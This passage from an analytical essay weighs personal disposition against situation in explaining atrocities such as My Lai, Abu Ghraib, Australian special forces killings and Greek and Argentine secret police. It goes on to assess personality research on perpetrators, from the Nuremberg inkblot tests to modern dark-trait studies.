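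Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, saw the killing from the air and landed several times to help villagers and try to stop it. He was better placed to intervene than Calley's men because he had a different commander and comrades and had not heard Medina's briefing. But an army reporter and a photographer who accompanied Charlie Company were also outsiders, and neither reported the crimes they saw. Being an outsider may have made it easier for Thompson to act, but it doesn't explain why he acted differently from them.

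Thompson complained to his superiors that same day, and other airmen confirmed his account. Officers at each level of command weakened the complaint before passing it on. The brigade commander, Colonel Oran Henderson, praised a group of Charlie Company's soldiers for their performance and asked them collectively whether they had seen any atrocities. He then reported that about 20 civilians had died by accident. Army directives required soldiers to report war crimes to their commanding officer, but did not make clear what to do if that officer had taken part.

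### Abu Ghraib

In late 2003, American military police at Abu Ghraib, a prison near Baghdad, beat and sexually humiliated Iraqi prisoners and photographed one another doing it. Officials in Washington blamed a few "bad apples" among the soldiers. Zimbardo, who had run the Stanford Prison Experiment and testified for one of the guards, blamed a "bad barrel", meaning the conditions in which the guards worked.

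The official reports on Abu Ghraib in 2004 gave some support to both dispositional and situational explanations. Major General Antonio Taguba found that soldiers had committed "sadistic, blatant, and wanton criminal abuses". He also found that their commanders had failed to train and supervise them, and that interrogators had asked guards to prepare prisoners for questioning. Major General George Fay blamed a small group of "morally corrupt" soldiers and civilians, along with failures of leadership at several levels. A panel under James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary, found no policy of abuse but held senior officials and commanders partly responsible. In 2008 the Senate Armed Services Committee went further and linked practices such as forced nudity and the use of dogs to interrogation techniques that Defence Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had approved for Guantánamo Bay.

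Schlesinger's panel noted that the photographed abuse at Abu Ghraib happened on the night shift in one cell block and was not part of any authorised interrogation. The day shift worked in the same overcrowded prison under the same failing command. This suggests that it mattered who was on duty at night, above all Charles Graner, whom a court martial later sentenced to ten years in prison. But the night shift also had less supervision, because fewer officers were around. Joseph Darby, a soldier from the same company, gave the photographs to investigators.

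The panel also found that abuse had occurred during interrogations, both at Abu Ghraib and elsewhere, so the night shift cannot explain all of it. A few rogue guards could account for the human pyramids in the photographs, but not for similar methods appearing in several prisons, which is better evidence that policy and command were at fault.

### Australian special forces in Afghanistan

In 2016 the head of the Australian army asked for an inquiry into rumours that special forces had murdered Afghans. Paul Brereton, a judge and army reserve general, led the inquiry and heard 423 witnesses. The *Afghanistan Inquiry Report* (Inspector-General of the Australian Defence Force, 2020) found credible information that Australian soldiers had unlawfully killed 39 people in 23 incidents and treated two others cruelly. Brereton counted 25 current or former personnel as perpetrators or accessories,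 a few of them more than once, and recommended that police investigate 19 people. "Credible information" means roughly that there are reasonable grounds for suspicion, so these are not findings of guilt.

None of the cases involved a disputable decision in the heat of battle, and most of the victims were already prisoners. Every witness understood that killing prisoners was forbidden. So panic and confusion explain very little in these cases, though they might excuse some of the first shots at My Lai.

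Brereton placed responsibility overwhelmingly on a small number of patrol commanders, who were corporals or sergeants. He judged that without them and their protégés the killings would never have begun. Some reportedly made junior soldiers shoot a prisoner as their first kill, a practice known as "blooding". The patrol would then place a weapon or radio beside the body and agree on a cover story. Brereton found no evidence that more senior officers knew about the murders, and if he is right, the patrol commanders initiated them.

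The junior soldiers were under a great deal of pressure. Brereton writes that a new trooper saw his patrol commander as a "demigod" who could make or break his career. Refusing the commander might cost the trooper his hard-won place in the regiment. Brereton thinks that beforehand, some of the Australians would have believed themselves incapable of murder. The Belgian officer cadets whom Tricoche and colleagues studied often refused to give shocks, but an experimenter had told them they could refuse.

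Two regiments supplied most of the task force, which allows a rough comparison. Brereton found a consistent pattern of misconduct in at least two squadrons of the Special Air Service Regiment (SAS), but not in the 2nd Commando Regiment. He thinks the main reason is that the commandos' officers stayed in practical command. In the SAS, sergeants and corporals were gatekeepers to selection, often had authority over new officers during training, and ostracised officers who tried to regain control. On operations, SAS officers usually watched from a distance and could not see what happened inside a compound.

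This explanation is plausible but uncertain. Brereton concedes that he may have had less success in getting the commandos to talk. The regiments also selected their own men, so their soldiers may have differed from the start. Some other popular explanations are weaker. Repeated deployments may have contributed, but the vast majority of special forces soldiers deployed repeatedly without committing war crimes. Australian Defence Magazine's *Brereton IGADF redacted report released* quotes the defence chief, Angus Campbell, on a "toxic competitiveness" between the SAS and the commandos. That rivalry involved both regiments, so it cannot by itself explain why the evidence points mainly to one.

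The authorities have acted against both individual soldiers and their unit. The army decided to disband one of the SAS subunits involved, according to The Canberra Times' *Afghanistan war crimes inquiry finds evidence of murder, cover-up*. Criminal cases have moved slowly, and police did not charge a former SAS soldier with a war crime murder until 2023. In April 2026 they arrested Ben Roberts-Smith, Australia's most decorated soldier, on charges of murdering or ordering the murder of five unarmed detainees between 2009 and 2012. He denies the charges, according to The New Daily's *'Never committed a war crime'* (2026). In mid-November he was on bail awaiting trial, according to The New Daily's *Ben Roberts-Smith's business empire takes a spirited turn* (2026). He had earlier lost a defamation case against newspapers, but civil courts require less proof than criminal ones.

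### How Greek conscripts learned to torture

Australian patrol commanders appear to have acted on their own initiative in drawing new men into killing. Greece's military dictatorship of 1967 to 1974 organised such preparation officially. Amnesty International's *The First Torturers' Trial 1975* (1977) describes the court martial of 32 members of the regime's military police, the ESA. In the regime's early years, trained officers carried out the torture, mainly to get information and deter opposition, and tried to leave no marks. After 1971 the main aim was to terrorise the student movement. Conscripts did much of the torturing, and their officers encouraged them to leave marks.

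In *The Education of a Torturer*, Gibson and Haritos-Fatouros examined the testimony of 21 former ESA soldiers. Mika Haritos-Fatouros, a Greek psychologist, also interviewed 16 of them at length. All had been drafted into the army, and the researchers found no record of delinquent or disturbed behaviour before their service.

The ESA first chose physically strong recruits from anticommunist families, then screened them again once they were serving. Michaelis Petrou, a former torturer, said a man had to keep his mouth shut, show aggression, be intelligent and strong, and be willing to inform on his comrades.

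From the start of training, instructors flogged recruits, made them run until they collapsed, and told them they were lucky to belong to the regime's most important force. Daily lectures taught them to see communists as enemies, and later their trainers called prisoners "worms". The men learned a private slang in which a "tea party" meant a group beating with fists and a "tea party with toast" meant one with clubs.

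New men approached torture in small steps. Each first carried food to prisoners, then stood guard while veterans tortured them. Occasionally a veteran told him to give a prisoner "some blows". Next he had to join group beatings, and later to use other methods. Finally the commander announced without warning that he was now a warder or chief torturer. Men who extracted confessions often got leave, and all received free meals, civilian clothes and help finding jobs after their service. They also lived in fear, because an officer had warned that any warder who helped a prisoner would take the prisoner's place.

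The gradual steps resemble Milgram's series of switches, but the ESA's training lasted much longer and made the recruit a victim first. Gibson and Haritos-Fatouros think such training can lead decent people to torture. The publisher of Haritos-Fatouros's later book describes the torturer as "not born, but made".

The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. The ESA selected for aggression and hostility to communists, so its torturers were not a random sample of conscripts. A clean record is also a crude measure of character. Even if none of the 16 interviewees had a disturbed past, as many as about 20 percent of such torturers could have had one. Most importantly, the researchers had no comparison group of recruits who went through the same training and refused or failed.

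Harsh training alone does not make soldiers commit atrocities either. Haritos-Fatouros told Daly, in *The ordinary people who are capable of evil*, that elite military training is similar everywhere, but only some states use the soldiers they train this way for atrocities. The Greek conscripts tortured because their superiors wanted prisoners tortured and had built a place to do it.

### Argentine officers with failing careers

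*Why Underachievers Dominate Secret Police Organizations*, Scharpf and Gläßel's study of Argentina, opens with a Greek military police officer's explanation of his service's recruitment: "We don't want clever people. We want mediocrities." The study has the comparison group that the Greek research lacks. Scharpf and Gläßel collected career records for all 4,287 army officers who graduated from Argentina's military academy between 1947 and 1975, 152 of whom served between 1975 and 1983 in Intelligence Battalion 601, the secret police unit at the centre of the dictatorship's kidnappings and murders.

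Cadets who graduated near the bottom of their class seldom got the advanced training they needed to rise, so they had the most to gain from joining the battalion. In Scharpf and Gläßel's model, an otherwise average infantry officer had a 2.5 percent chance of joining if he graduated top of his class and a 9 percent chance if he graduated bottom. Members stayed in the army 16 months longer on average than officers with similar records, and they retired at higher ranks.

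Incentives can therefore draw people into a cruel institution even when nobody is looking for sadists. The University of Copenhagen's *Banal but brutal* (2026), which presents the political scientists' later book, says the explanation is fear of a stalled career, "not about fanaticism or sadism". In their account, the same fear leads other officers to join coups against dictators, which suggests that it makes people willing to take many kinds of drastic steps.

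But Scharpf and Gläßel could account only for an officer's age, branch and training. They did not measure sadism, callousness or any other personality trait, so they cannot rule out personality as an explanation. About a fifth of a cadet's final grade came from athletics and discipline, and much of the rest included military leadership, so an impulsive or callous cadet might have earned poor marks and also been more willing to torture.

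Bottom-ranked officers all faced similar career pressure, but each had only a 9 percent chance of joining the battalion, which does not imply a strong tendency to become a torturer. Some of those who didn't join may have applied and been turned down, since officers could request a posting but the general staff decided. The records don't distinguish these men from those who never wanted to go. The officers who joined may have differed from equally frustrated classmates in their willingness to torture prisoners for a promotion.

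The army also sorted men after they joined. New members with poor academy records were more likely to go to the department that carried out abductions than to the battalion's other departments. They apparently had little say in their assignments, so ambition explains only part of where they ended up.

### Why violence clusters

A few people can produce a large difference between units when they lead small groups, are willing to start the violence, and have no superior watching them. Suppose an army has 200 patrols, each with a commander and five junior soldiers, and ten of the commanders would murder prisoners if they could. Officers closely supervise half the patrols, including those led by five of these ten commanders, and prevent murders there. The other five commanders murder prisoners, and three juniors in each of their patrols join in.

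Investigators would find 20 murderers in five patrols and none in the other 195. Fifteen of the 20 would have killed no prisoners under a different commander, so most of the murderers would be fairly ordinary soldiers. Yet replacing ten of the 1,200 men would have prevented every murder, and so would supervising all the patrols.

Units can also pass violence on to new members. In the SAS, established sergeants and corporals helped decide who joined, and in the ESA, older servicemen trained and threatened the new ones. A brutal commander who chooses or trains his successors can leave behind a brutal unit, even if later recruits arrive with no wish to hurt anyone. Incentives like those in Argentina may strengthen this effect by bringing in men who need to please their superiors.

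Some of the clustering may reflect which units investigators learned about. Thompson and Darby spoke up, but in other units perhaps nobody did. The Peers inquiry's chapter on suppression, available on Famous Trials, notes that nobody in Bravo Company reported its killings to outsiders. Peers discovered them while investigating Charlie Company.

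## Personality research: from tests of Nazi leaders to dark traits

Court records and inquiries contain little about how callous the killers were before they killed. Some psychologists tried to fill this gap by testing known perpetrators, beginning with the Nazi leaders on trial at Nuremberg. Others measured callousness and sadism in ordinary people and then observed whom they were willing to hurt.

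### Inkblots at Nuremberg

In 1945 two American officers in the Nuremberg prison, Douglas Kelley and Gustave Gilbert, gave the defendants the Rorschach test. The person taking it says what each of ten inkblots might be, and the tester then asks what in the blot suggested it. Experts score what the person saw, whether they responded to shape, colour or shading, and whether they used the whole blot or a detail.

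Kelley, a psychiatrist, was an authority on the inkblot test but spoke no German. Gilbert, a psychologist, spoke German but had almost no experience with the test, and he loathed the prisoners. The Paris Review's *The Nazi Mind*, an extract from Damion Searls's history of the test, reports that Kelley tested eight men and Gilbert sixteen. They tested five of the same men, so 19 took the test in all.

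In the lecture *Anatomy of Malice*, the psychiatrist Joel Dimsdale (2013) recounts that both testers thought the defendants were sane but agreed on little else. Gilbert considered them narcissistic psychopaths, ruthless and unfeeling behind a friendly manner. Kelley thought they were products of their environment. Men like Hermann Göring, he wrote, were "not rare" and sat behind big desks all over America.

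Gilbert and Kelley disagreed mainly about how common men of Göring's type were. Gilbert thought they were abnormal, while Kelley thought every country had plenty of them and that Germany had given some of them the opportunity to seize power. Historians of the dispute usually treat Gilbert as a believer in dispositions and Kelley as a believer in situations, but Kelley also attributed a disposition to these men, whom he described as dominant, aggressive, egocentric and lacking in conscience.

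The inkblots could not settle this, because the testers read into them what they already believed. Göring had flicked his finger at a red patch on one card. After the verdict, Gilbert told him that the gesture was an attempt to wipe away blood and showed he was a moral coward. Florence Miale and Michael Selzer made the same mistake in their 1975 analysis of Gilbert's records, which they wrote knowing whose records they were. They described the men as a uniform group of psychopaths, "distinctly savage and devilish". Rudolf Hess, Hitler's former deputy, had seen in one blot the mask of an island savage with red eyes and a red beard. According to Discover's *Rorschach Tests at the Nuremberg Trials*, Miale and Selzer read this as a sign of violent emotion cut off from reality. They might have interpreted the same answer more charitably if a clergyman had given it.

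Molly Harrower, a leading Rorschach expert, tested that suspicion. In 1976 she sent ten specialists unlabeled records from the war criminals, Unitarian ministers and psychiatric patients, and asked them to sort the records in whatever way made most sense. The specialists sorted them by how well the people seemed to function, and none grouped the Nazis together. She then presented the records in their true groups and offered a list of possible labels. Different specialists took the Nazis for members of the clergy, a cross-section of the middle class, or superior adults in the public eye. Some thought the psychiatric patients were political assassins.

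Later researchers replaced judgement with computer analysis and a standard scoring system. *Rorschach Records of Nazi War Criminals* (Zillmer, Archer and Castino, 1989) used this approach on the records of leaders who had received death or life sentences. They had no single mental disorder in common, and some were more disturbed than others. The original testers had thought that the foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop, seemed markedly disturbed and that the banker Hjalmar Schacht seemed exceptionally well adjusted. A video from the educational organisation Facing History and Ourselves describes every defendant except the propagandist Julius Streicher as well within the bounds of normality. This is an overstatement, because individual defendants could have had disorders that the group did not share.

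The leaders had mostly given orders, and Harrower wondered whether the men who carried them out would test differently. In *The Quest for the Nazi Personality* (1995), Zillmer, Harrower and colleagues added nearly 200 test records from rank-and-file Nazis, including Danish collaborators and German occupation personnel. They concluded that the "Nazi personality" was a myth.

The leaders' inkblot results are good evidence against the popular idea that Nazi war criminals had a recognisable type of mind, but much weaker evidence that personality made no difference. The leaders took the test in solitary confinement after losing a war, with execution likely. There was no comparison group of German politicians who had declined a chance to join Hitler's government. Inkblot answers also may not reveal a man's indifference to other people's deaths, even to experts. Göring, Streicher and Schacht could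 have had quite different personalities and still all have been more callous than most people.

Striking individual cases have also had too much influence. The labour leader Robert Ley killed himself before the trial, and army pathologists who dissected his brain reported long-standing degeneration of the frontal lobes. The US Army's surgeon general declared that this was enough to explain Ley's behaviour. Even if he was right, Ley's brain damage could not explain the behaviour of the other defendants. Dimsdale later wrote a book that concentrates on Ley, Hess, Göring and Streicher. In his review, *Putting the Third Reich on the Couch* (Mosaic, 2016), David Mikics objects that these seem to be the four most abnormal of the 22 defendants, and that most of the others lied and evaded questions at the trial in perfectly ordinary ways.

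### Authoritarianism and the SS

Other researchers looked for a single trait, authoritarianism, which combines submission to authority with hostility to outsiders. On Adorno and colleagues' F scale (F for fascism), people rated statements such as "Obedience and respect for authority are the most important virtues children should learn." The theory behind the scale was that harsh, hierarchical parenting produces adults who defer to the strong and despise the weak. Fahrenberg and Steiner (2004), in *Adorno und die Autoritäre Persönlichkeit*, argue that Adorno contributed less to this work than people assume, and that the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm deserves more credit for its foundations.

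The scale had a serious flaw. Agreeing with a statement always counted as authoritarian, so people who tend to agree with any statement score high. Education also affects the scores. If one group of soldiers left school earlier than another, it may look more authoritarian for that reason alone.

Between 1962 and 1966, John Steiner, a Prague-born sociologist who had survived Auschwitz and other camps, used the scale to test 229 former members of the SS, including its military branch, the Waffen-SS, and 202 veterans of the regular armed forces. Funk (2022) notes that few victims of Nazi persecution later studied perpetrators. Steiner and the psychologist Jochen Fahrenberg reported in 1970 that the SS men were more authoritarian, but the two groups also differed in schooling, occupation and rank, which could have produced the gap. Steiner's reanalysis, *Autoritäre Einstellung und Statusmerkmale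 von ehemaligen Angehörigen der Waffen-SS und SS* (2000), matched individual SS men with ordinary veterans on all three, and the difference remained.

Unlike the Nuremberg tests, this study had a comparison group of similar Germans who had lived through the same war. But the men answered in 1965, about two decades after the war ended. Authoritarian men may have been more likely to join the SS, the SS may have made its members authoritarian, or the veterans who kept its values may have been more willing to answer a sociologist's questions. The study also grouped the men by organisation rather than by conduct. Some of the regular soldiers may have shot civilians, and some of the SS men may only have fought at the front. The study therefore provides only indirect evidence about who was cruel.

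Henry Dicks, a British psychiatrist, examined more than 1,000 German prisoners of war without a comparison group. *The Quest for the Nazi Personality* recounts that he estimated 36 percent were committed or nearly committed Nazis and described the average German soldier as tense, industrious, meticulous and too respectful of authority. It also points out that this description might fit soldiers in most armies, and that Dicks had excluded all non-German prisoners.

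The backgrounds of SS volunteers also do not suggest that the organisation drew mainly on misfits. *Debunking the Myth of the Volunteers* (2013) examines the lives of Swiss, Swedish and Danish men who became Waffen-SS officers, and rejects the common view that they were criminal or unstable outsiders. Like the demographic studies of Rwandan killers, this evidence rules out an obvious kind of abnormality but does not show whether the volunteers were colder than their neighbours.

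### Dark traits and real choices

Modern personality psychologists assume that everyone is callous to some degree and measure how much. They rarely look for a distinct type of person who commits atrocities. Much of their work concerns the dark tetrad of sadism, psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism. People high in sadism enjoy causing or watching suffering. Those high in psychopathy lack empathy and guilt and behave impulsively and antisocially. Those high in Machiavellianism see others as there to be exploited and plan accordingly, and those high in narcissism think their importance entitles them to more than other people.

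People who score high on one of these traits tend to score high on the others. In 2018, Morten Moshagen, Benjamin Hilbig and Ingo Zettler proposed that the traits share a core, which they named the dark factor, or D: the tendency to pursue one's own benefit to the detriment of others, together with beliefs that justify doing so. *On the (number of) aversive traits it takes* uses psychopathy as an example. Psychopathy combines meanness, which is part of the core, with a lack of self-control, which is not, since cruelty and impulsiveness can occur separately.

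Hilbig et al. (2022) write that D predicts many kinds of behaviour in which people gain at others' expense. This is partly to be expected, because psychologists devised the dark traits to account for such behaviour. If a man agrees that he enjoys hurting people and then hurts someone, his answer has predicted his conduct without explaining it. The prediction is still informative when the behaviour is new to him and requires him to give something up, and researchers have set up experiments of that kind.

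In *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism*, Erin Buckels, Daniel Jones and Delroy Paulhus (2013) asked 71 people to choose one of four unpleasant jobs: killing live bugs, helping the experimenter kill them, cleaning dirty toilets or putting a hand in ice water. The bugs were woodlice with names such as Muffin, and the supposed killing machine was a coffee grinder that made a crunching sound but left them unharmed. Götz and colleagues later used a similar machine. Nineteen people chose to kill the bugs, 19 to help, 24 to clean toilets and nine to put a hand in ice water. Those who chose to kill had the highest average sadism scores, and the more sadistic among them said they had enjoyed it more.

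Some of the 19 probably just wanted to avoid the toilets and cold water. The second experiment is more convincing because hurting the victim had no practical advantage. Participants played a game in which they could punish an opponent with blasts of noise, and the opponent never retaliated. When blasting was easy, people high in several dark traits did more of it. When participants first had to do a tedious task to earn a blast, only sadism predicted who would do the task.

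*Sadism and Aggressive Behavior*, by David Chester, Nathan DeWall and Brian Enjaian (2019), reports eight studies with a total of 2,255 participants, who could, for example, make a stranger eat hot sauce or blast someone with noise. More sadistic people were more aggressive, both towards those who had provoked them and towards those who had done nothing. This held when the researchers accounted for general aggressiveness, impulsivity and other dark traits. Sadistic people also felt better while they were being aggressive if they thought the victim was suffering, but afterwards they felt worse than before.

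These findings support the claim that some people hurt others because they enjoy it. Obedience experiments could barely address this claim because, when Milgram let participants choose the shock level, too few gave severe shocks to show what set them apart. Buckels and colleagues found that a short questionnaire can identify people who are more likely to choose to cause harm.

The size of the effect is harder to estimate. The bug experiment was too small to give more than a rough figure. The experiments by Chester and colleagues had a combined sample so large that even a correlation of 0.05 would be significant, so significance alone is little evidence of a strong effect. The harms were also mild, and someone who chooses to crush a woodlouse might be horrified at the thought of crushing a person's hand.

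Research on offenders gives a better idea of how strongly such traits predict serious harm. The review *From Stable Traits to Dynamic Mechanisms* reports that dark traits have more direct links with violence and reoffending than general personality traits do. Anne-Marie Leistico and colleagues (2008) combined 95 studies, with nearly 16,000 people, that compared scores on the best-known psychopathy checklists with antisocial conduct. The difference between those who offended or broke institutional rules and those who did not averaged 0.55 standard deviations. If the two groups are equal in size, this converts to a correlation of

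0.55 / √(0.55² + 4) = 0.55 / 2.07 ≈ 0.27.

That is somewhat less than the effect of moving Milgram's learner from behind a wall to within the participant's reach. The emotional and interpersonal traits of psychopathy, such as coldness and manipulation, also predicted less than impulsiveness and an antisocial way of life, with a difference of 0.38 standard deviations compared with 0.60. The second figure is partly circular, because the checklists count earlier misbehaviour as evidence of psychopathy. A callous person with good self-control may therefore be much less likely to end up in prison than the word "psychopath" suggests, though he may not be less dangerous.

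### A small group of violent offenders

If some people are much more inclined than others to hurt someone, a small number of people should commit a large share of ordinary violence. Örjan Falk and colleagues (2014) counted convictions for violent crime from 1973 to 2004 among the 2.4 million people in Sweden's national registers who were born there between 1958 and 1980. Of these people, 3.9 percent had at least one conviction. The 24,342 people with three or more made up 1 percent of the population and accounted for 63 percent of all convictions.

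Chance cannot produce a concentration this extreme, even though picking out the people with the most convictions guarantees that they will have a large share. Everyone else with a record had one or two convictions, so the average for the whole population must have been below 0.16 per person. If convictions had fallen on Swedes at random at that rate, fewer than one person in a thousand would have had three or more, but ten in a thousand did.

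Persistent offenders were much more likely than occasional ones to be men, to have a diagnosed personality disorder, and to have been first convicted before age 19. They also had more problems with drugs and more convictions for other crimes. Character is probably part of the explanation, but convictions are imperfect evidence of a cruel disposition. A man who fights when drunk may have five convictions without being especially callous. A first conviction can also make another more likely if he loses his job and is put among other violent men.

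Violence seems to have been more concentrated among a few offenders in Sweden than in Rwanda. Among Swedes with any violent conviction, the worst quarter averaged almost five times as many such convictions as the rest. In Rwanda's community courts, the most active 11 percent of violent offenders averaged about 2.7 times as many recorded crimes as the others. Participation was also far wider in Rwanda. Straus estimated that 14 to 17 percent of Hutu men took part in about 100 days, whereas the Swedish offenders, even if all had been men, would have made up about 8 percent of Swedish men over three decades. The two legal systems counted crimes too differently for the exact figures to be closely compared. But one would expect a difference in this direction if disposition largely determines who is violent in a peaceful country, while a state that organises killing brings in many people who would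 otherwise have hurt nobody.

### How common dark traits are

The Swedish figures count only convictions. The essay *What is malevolence?*, written for readers concerned about long-term risks to humanity, collects estimates of how common dark traits are.

| What researchers counted | Who took part | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy, by any test | 11,497 adults in 16 samples | 4.5% |
| Psychopathy, by the standard clinical checklist | The subset of samples that used it | 1.2% |
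| Narcissistic personality disorder, with at least one symptom causing problems | 43,093 American adults | 6.2% |
| The same disorder, with every counted symptom causing distress or problems | The same adults | 1.0% |
| Would like to make some people suffer, even at the cost of going to hell with them | More than 37,000 people in over 30 countries | 16.7% |
| Would take a punch if someone they disliked got two | The same people | 21.1% |
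| Deny that hurting people would make them very uncomfortable | The same people | 11.8% |

The figures in the table depend heavily on where researchers set the cut-off. Both figures for narcissistic personality disorder come from the same survey, but fewer than a sixth as many people meet the stricter criteria. These traits vary by degree, with no natural cut-off, so neither set of criteria is the correct one. A statement like "one person in a hundred is a psychopath" therefore means very little unless it names the test used.

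Sampling adds more uncertainty. The margin of error runs from 1.6 to 7.9 percent for the 4.5 percent estimate, and from almost zero to 3.7 percent for the estimate from the clinical checklist. Samples of managers, executives and some other professional groups gave 12.9 percent, but there were too few samples to represent everyone in such jobs. *What is malevolence?* also reports that about 3 percent of people who completed the D questionnaire on its creators' website scored at least 4 out of 5. People who seek out such a test may well have darker personalities than average, or may just be more curious.

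In the pooled sample, 16.7 percent said they would like to make some people suffer, a startling figure that is easy to misuse. It is a raw percentage, although the researchers published weights for correcting each country's sample. Joking and careless respondents are a lesser problem. Even if 4 percent of the sample were insincere and all of them agreed, removing them would still leave about 13 percent. A habit of agreeing with any statement, the flaw that spoiled the F scale, does not explain the answers, since nearly 12 percent gave a callous answer to an item about discomfort by disagreeing with it.

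The meaning of the answers is less clear. The statement concerns "some people", so respondents could think of anyone, including a man who had raped their sister. The mention of hell makes it sound more like revenge than pleasure. In a large German survey in 2021, about 12 percent said that they take revenge for serious wrongs. Wanting a hated enemy to suffer is cruel if one acts on it, but it differs from wanting to hurt a stranger who has done nothing, as the sadists did in the noise experiments. Respondents were also only expressing a wish on a screen. For these reasons, the figure does not show that one person in six is a sadist.

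On the other hand, *What is malevolence?* argues that people are more likely to hide such wishes than to invent them, so the true share may be higher. Respondents to an anonymous survey have little to lose by being honest, much less than a job applicant would.

### Genes, societies and practice

Situations are among the causes of dispositions. A child who grows up among violent people may become a callous adult and carry that callousness into every new setting. Whether cruelty is attributed to the person or the situation therefore depends on how far back one traces its causes.

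Some of the difference between people is genetic. Researchers estimate how much by comparing identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. Suppose the antisocial behaviour of identical twins correlates at 0.50 and that of fraternal twins at 0.30. The simplest estimate doubles the gap:

heritability = 2 × (0.50 − 0.30) = 0.40.

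Twin studies assume that parents and schools treat fraternal twins as much alike as identical ones. Soo Hyun Rhee and Irwin Waldman (2002) combined 51 twin and adoption studies of antisocial behaviour and estimated that genes accounted for 41 percent of the differences between people. The family environment that siblings share accounted for 16 percent, and the remaining 43 percent came from experiences they do not share and from measurement error.

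Antisocial behaviour includes theft and lying, so the heritability of cruelty could be higher or lower. The figure also describes only differences within a population at one time. A twin study in Hamburg in 1930 might have shown which policemen were more callous than their colleagues and why, but it could not have predicted that hundreds of them would be shooting Jewish families twelve years later, because the change in circumstances affected them all.

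*Aversive societal conditions explain differences in “dark” personality across countries* (Zettler, Lilleholt and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of how societies might shape dark traits. It used answers to the D questionnaire from 1,791,542 people in 183 countries and from 144,576 people in the 50 American states. For each country and state, the team combined rates of corruption, inequality, poverty and homicide from 2000 to 2004 into an index of bad conditions. They chose a period about 20 years before people took the questionnaire so that the conditions would precede the answers.

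People in places with worse conditions had higher scores. The association was stronger among younger people and in more individualistic societies, and held up when the team used a different index, based on tax evasion, political fraud and similar rule-breaking. In the University of Copenhagen's *“Dark” personality thrives in societies with corruption and inequality*, Zettler explains that people who see others break rules without consequences learn to think of themselves first. The university calls the association moderate, but Zettler called it small in BBC Science Focus' *These are the countries with the darkest personalities, according to science*.

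The word "explain" in the study's title is too strong, because the design does not identify a cause. The team did not assign levels of corruption to countries, nor did it study a reform or an accident of history that changed conditions in one place but not in a similar one. Corrupt countries differ from others in religion, schooling, wealth and much else, any of which could affect how people answer. The gap of 20 years doesn't solve the problem, because a society's habits can last much longer. If selfish behaviour was already common in 1990, it could have produced both the corruption of 2002 and the answers of the 2020s.

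Migration is another possible explanation, at least for the American states. *Regional Personality Differences in Great Britain* describes evidence that people move to places that suit them, and that agreeable people are less inclined to leave their home towns. Ruthless people might therefore have gathered in some states rather than become ruthless by living there. Dolan (2025), in *Dark personality traits flourish in these specific environments, huge new study reveals*, notes that the team did not know how long participants had lived where they took the test.

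Average scores were below the midpoint of the scale in every country, so careless answers also push a country's average up. Suppose sincere respondents in two countries both average 2.30 on the scale from 1 to 5, but a tenth of respondents in one country answer at random and average 3. That country's average becomes 0.9 × 2.30 + 0.1 × 3 = 2.37, so its people look slightly more malevolent although they are no different. Even sincere answers may not be comparable. Someone who sees suffering every day may find it less hard to watch than someone in a quiet suburb, without caring any less about the people suffering.

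Zettler's theory may still be right. It fits common sense, and the association appeared both between countries and within one country. But the sample of 1.8 million participants makes the theory look better established than it is, because a large sample reduces random error without fixing the other problems.

Violence may be a stronger influence than corruption or poverty. Thomas Elbert, Roland Weierstall and their colleagues have interviewed combatants in several African conflicts about appetitive aggression, their term for an attraction to violence for its own sake. In a questionnaire, they ask, for example, whether beating an opponent is more fun when one sees him bleed, and many fighters say it is. In 2011 the group reported on 269 Rwandan prisoners accused or convicted of taking part in the genocide. Those who had committed more kinds of crime found violence more appealing. Prisoners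 who had been through more horrors had more symptoms of traumatic stress, but among men with similar experiences, those who enjoyed violence had fewer symptoms.

The researchers suggest that learning to enjoy violence protects fighters from being overwhelmed by it. This would help explain why some policemen of Battalion 101 who vomited at Józefów later volunteered for firing squads. But the prisoners answered many years after 1994, and nobody knows how they felt about violence before that year. Men who already liked hurting people may have committed more kinds of crime and been less troubled by what they did.

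Child soldiers are a somewhat better test, since few children join an armed group because they already enjoy killing. Katharin Hermenau and colleagues (2013) interviewed 200 former combatants in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Those who had grown up in armed groups reported more attraction to violence than those who had joined as adults. Recruiters may have picked the more aggressive boys, but it is more plausible that years of fighting during childhood changed them.

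Experimenters can rule out selection, but only with trivial harms. In *Killing Begets Killing* (2007), Andy Martens and colleagues assigned students to drop either one bug or five into a fake grinder as practice for a timed task. During the task, students worked at their own pace, and those who had killed five in practice killed more, but only if they felt at least slightly similar to bugs. The researchers think that people keep killing partly to convince themselves that the first killings were acceptable. The experiment shows that killing can lead to more killing in people who did not choose to start, but not that the students came to like it.

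In 1999, Roy Baumeister and Keith Campbell suggested how people might come to enjoy violence. A first act of violence causes revulsion, and the body reacts with a pleasant feeling that restores its balance. With repetition the revulsion fades and the pleasant reaction grows, much as a parachutist's terror gives way to exhilaration. They thought sadism could become addictive in this way. According to *What is malevolence?*, nobody seems to have tested this directly. If they are right, when an army makes reluctant recruits kill, some of them will eventually kill without being ordered to.

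## Leaders and initiators: how a few people can move many

Somebody has to decide that an army will kill civilians before it can harden reluctant recruits to do so. Most of the killers in Poland and Rwanda may have been fairly ordinary, but the people who directed them were not necessarily so. Unusual dispositions could therefore matter a great deal among leaders even if they matter little among the people who carry out the killing. A callous dictator can have millions of people killed, far more than the dozens a callous policeman can kill.

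### Hitler, Stalin and Mao

Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, argue that leaders with dark personalities contributed to several of the worst atrocities of the twentieth century. In their view, Hitler, Stalin and Mao had both very strong dark traits and extreme power. People with such traits often crave power, and they have an advantage when a state is unstable, because rivals who are unwilling to betray and murder tend to lose. Once in power, they do harm that a different leader might not have done.

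The evidence for the traits is mostly reports of how the three men behaved. Stalin turned on old friends, gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims and ordered their loved ones to watch. Mao took pleasure in watching torture. Hitler had the men who plotted to kill him in 1944 hanged with piano wire and had their deaths filmed. According to Albert Speer, his armaments minister, Hitler loved the film and had it shown repeatedly.

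Nobody gave any of these men a personality test, so biographers have to diagnose them from memoirs, rumours and official papers. Speer, who wrote one of those memoirs, had good reason after the war to distance himself from Hitler. Even the psychologists at Nuremberg, who examined the prisoners in person, read what they already believed into the inkblot tests. The killings can't serve as evidence of character here either, because a historian who infers Stalin's callousness from the Great Terror can't then use that callousness to explain it.

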